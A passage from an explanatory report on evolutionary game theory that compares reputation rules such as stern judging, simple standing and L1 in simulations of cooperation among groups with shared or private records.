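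Murase and Hilbe then divided the population into a very large number of groups of 50. All encounters still take place inside a group, so θ = 1, but Nakamura and Masuda's stability conditions do not apply because the members of a group share no record. The division affects only whom people copy. They mostly copy members of their own group, so everyone in a group usually has the same strategy. Occasionally someone copies a member of another group or, more rarely, tries a new strategy.

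Under these conditions, almost everyone cooperated over a wide range of benefits and error rates. The most common strategies were L1 and a variant of it whose followers are discriminators in the sense used here.

Groups help because a few groups of defectors always survive, and defection can spread from them to groups of unconditional cooperators. People in this model sometimes copy those who do worse. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, so that a member of a group of unconditional cooperators earns 2 and a member of a group of defectors earns 0. If the cooperator looks at the defector, she copies him with a probability of about 12 percent. She then does very well as the only defector in her group, so others copy her and defection takes over. In a group that follows L1, a lone defector gets a bad reputation and defection usually fails to spread. The surviving defectors therefore keep unconditional cooperators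 from taking over the population, but only if there are enough groups.

Without strategies that consider the donor's own reputation, most groups ended up defecting, and cooperation usually stayed below 50 percent.

L1 flourished at b/c = 3, although in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's analysis it resists invasion by unconditional cooperators only when b/c is below about 2. Both results can be right, because unconditional cooperators do slightly better than L1's followers inside a group, but the groups they take over do not survive for long.

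### Copying neighbours on a network

Podder, Righi and Takács (2021), in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, also varied whom people copy, but on networks without separate groups, where anyone could meet anyone. People learned a stranger's reputation either from a public record or by asking the stranger's neighbours. They copied either their most successful neighbour or the strategy with the highest average payoff in the whole population. Podder and colleagues tested each of the leading eight norms at b/c = 2 while unconditional defectors kept entering.

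All eight rules sustained cooperation when information was complete and accurate. When information was incomplete or inaccurate, the four rules that give a bad donor a good reputation for refusing a bad recipient, including simple standing and stern judging, were the most fragile. If people asked neighbours about reputations but copied from the whole population, these four rules failed when fewer than a quarter of a person's neighbours knew about the latest act, and they needed about 40 percent for nearly full cooperation. The other four, including L1, needed fewer informed neighbours, which supports Murase and Hilbe's explanation of L1's success.

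Cooperation survived faster changes of strategy when individuals copied their neighbours instead of the whole population. When information was scarce, however, copying neighbours helped only the two strictest rules and made things worse for the other six. Podder and colleagues did not introduce unconditional cooperators, so their results do not cover the main threat to simple standing.

### Earlier simulations with islands and tribes

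The idea that groups might protect cooperation is older. According to Nakamura and Masuda, Brandt and Sigmund studied private records on separate islands in *The logic of reprobation* (2004) and found that, under variants of stern judging, discriminators and unconditional cooperators were common if offspring stayed on the island where they were born. Without islands, defectors invade discriminators under such rules in most models with private records.

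Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated competition between reputation rules in 64 tribes of 64 people. Each tribe had its own rule and a public record. People dealt only with members of their own tribe, so θ was again 1. They chose among 16 ways of behaving by copying successful members of their tribe. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict, and the one with the higher average payoff was more likely to win. The losing tribe's rule then shifted toward the winning tribe's, and a few members of the winning tribe moved into the losing one.

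A rule in this model consists of eight verdicts, one for each combination of the donor's act and the two players' reputations. Pacheco and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each value of b and recorded which verdicts prevailed in more than half of them. Together these verdicts made up stern judging, whichever form of conflict the researchers used. They attribute the rule's success to its clarity, since in every encounter one act is good and the other is bad, and a single good act restores a lost reputation.

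The invasion threshold cannot explain this victory, since Glynatsi and colleagues found the same threshold for simple standing and stern judging with a public record. Tribes compete on their average payoffs while new mutants keep arriving, and the threshold doesn't measure success in that competition.

Kessinger and colleagues object that in such models no individual can change rules alone. A rule that benefits a whole tribe might never spread if people had to adopt it one by one. The tribes also never interact with each other, so their records cannot come into conflict. Tribe size may also matter, since Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016) found in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* that the rules that best support cooperation depend on the size of the community.

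### When groups that deal with each other use different rules

Nakamura and Masuda considered this case in another set of simulations. Some groups used stern judging and the rest used simple standing, with 8 or 20 groups in all, θ = 0.6 and c = 1. Everyone was a discriminator and no group changed its rule. Nakamura and Masuda compared the average payoffs under the two rules and inferred which would spread if groups adopted the more profitable one.

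At b = 2, stern groups always earned more. At b = 6, they earned more only if there were many of them, so whichever rule was already common would take over. The same was true at b = 4 with 20 groups. At b = 4 with 8 groups, simple-standing groups earned more only when exactly two or three groups were stern. One or two stern groups could therefore coexist with the others, but if four were stern, the rest would become stern too.

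This report's own rough calculation explains most of this. Suppose only the hill observer judges sternly, marking outsiders as bad if they help anyone marked bad in the hill record. That record soon lists as bad many outsiders whom the other villages consider good. Each time Carla refuses to help one of them, she saves c and loses b(1 − θ), as before, so she gains overall at b = 2 but not at b = 6.

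Her refusals also deprive other villages of help, which improves the hill's relative position, especially if few other villages share the loss. With eight villages and b = 4, the gains and losses nearly cancel.

If most villages already judge sternly, a lenient village gains little. Its people help more outsiders, but stern observers elsewhere still approve of them only about half the time.

### When people can move to another group

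Kessinger and colleagues let people switch between two gossip groups, each with its own record and rule. Everyone is a discriminator. People compare payoffs and may join a more successful person's group, adopting both its record and its rule. In most cases, everyone eventually ends up in one group.

If both groups use the same rule, the larger one usually wins. Its members share a record with more people, so they less often help someone who would refuse them. If the rules differ, a minority can win. When the groups are the same size, the first one grows if

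(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0.

Here g₁₂ is the share of group 1's members whom group 2 considers good, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The first part compares cooperation inside the two groups, and the second compares the help that members of each group receive from the other. A group that grows when the two groups are equal in size can also win when it starts with somewhat less than half the population.

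With both kinds of error at 2 percent, stern judges and followers of simple standing each consider 96 percent of their own group good. But followers of simple standing help 83 percent of the stern judges, who help only 75 percent of them. Stern judging therefore has the advantage whatever the benefit of cooperation, and it can usually spread from a minority against the other rules too. Both stern judging and simple standing can displace image scoring, however small their initial share.

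Insularity strengthens stern judging further. If people interact less with outsiders, the second part of the condition is multiplied by ω, and cooperation within the group matters more. Stern judges cooperate well with each other, and insularity reduces what they lose by helping outsiders who would not help them.

Stern judging needs a shared record to do this well. It performed poorly when Kessinger and colleagues let the members of a group share a rule but keep private records. Simple standing generally won under those conditions, particularly when benefits were high.

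The exception among the four basic rules is a contest between stern judging and shunning at b = 2 with random mixing. Stern judges consider 97 percent of their own group good, and shunners 10 percent of theirs. But stern judges help 36 percent of shunners, while shunners help only 7 percent of stern judges. With c = 1, the two parts of the condition are 0.87 and −0.87, so groups of equal size are almost exactly matched. Kessinger and colleagues' full calculation gives shunning a slight edge.

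As the shunning group grows, the population passes through a stage in which discriminators cannot keep out defectors, but none appear in this contest because everyone's behaviour is fixed. If people could change their behaviour as well as their group, defectors might take over before everyone had joined the shunning group. When benefits are high enough to remove this danger, stern judging beats shunning even when it starts in the minority.

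### Winning between groups and surviving within them

For eight groups and θ = 0.6, the table compares the payoffs in Nakamura and Masuda's mixed populations with the invasion thresholds. It uses the corrected limit for unconditional cooperators under simple standing, which is about 3.3 here. The limit for defectors under stern judging is about 1.63.

| b/c | Rule with the higher payoff | If all groups use simple standing | If all groups judge sternly |
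|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Stern judging | Stable | Defectors invade |
| 2 | Stern judging | Stable | Stable |
| 4 | Stern judging, unless two or three groups are stern | Cooperators invade | Stable |
| 6 | Whichever is common | Cooperators invade | Stable |

Nakamura and Masuda did not report results for b/c = 1.5, but stern groups must be ahead there too. Reputations in these runs do not depend on b, so the difference in payoff between the rules is linear in b. Stern groups are ahead at b = 2 and would be ahead at b = 0 because they give less help, so they must also be ahead at every value in between.

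At b/c = 1.5, competition between groups would thus replace a rule that protects discriminators with one that does not. Stern groups win because their members save the cost of helping many outsiders. The comparison includes only groups of discriminators, so it cannot show that defectors can invade the winners.

The opposite mismatch at b/c = 6 is less serious. If simple standing is common, it wins the competition between groups, and unconditional cooperators can invade the discriminators who follow it. But by the earlier estimate, discriminators would still make up about 40 percent of the mixture, well above the 17 percent needed to keep out defectors.

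In Kessinger and colleagues' model, there is no such danger when stern judging takes over, because people who join the winning group also adopt its record. Once everyone has joined, the record is public. Discriminators then resist defectors if b/c is above about 1.06, with both kinds of error at 2 percent. In Nakamura and Masuda's model, a village that adopts its neighbours' rule keeps its own observer, so the villages still disagree about whom to help.
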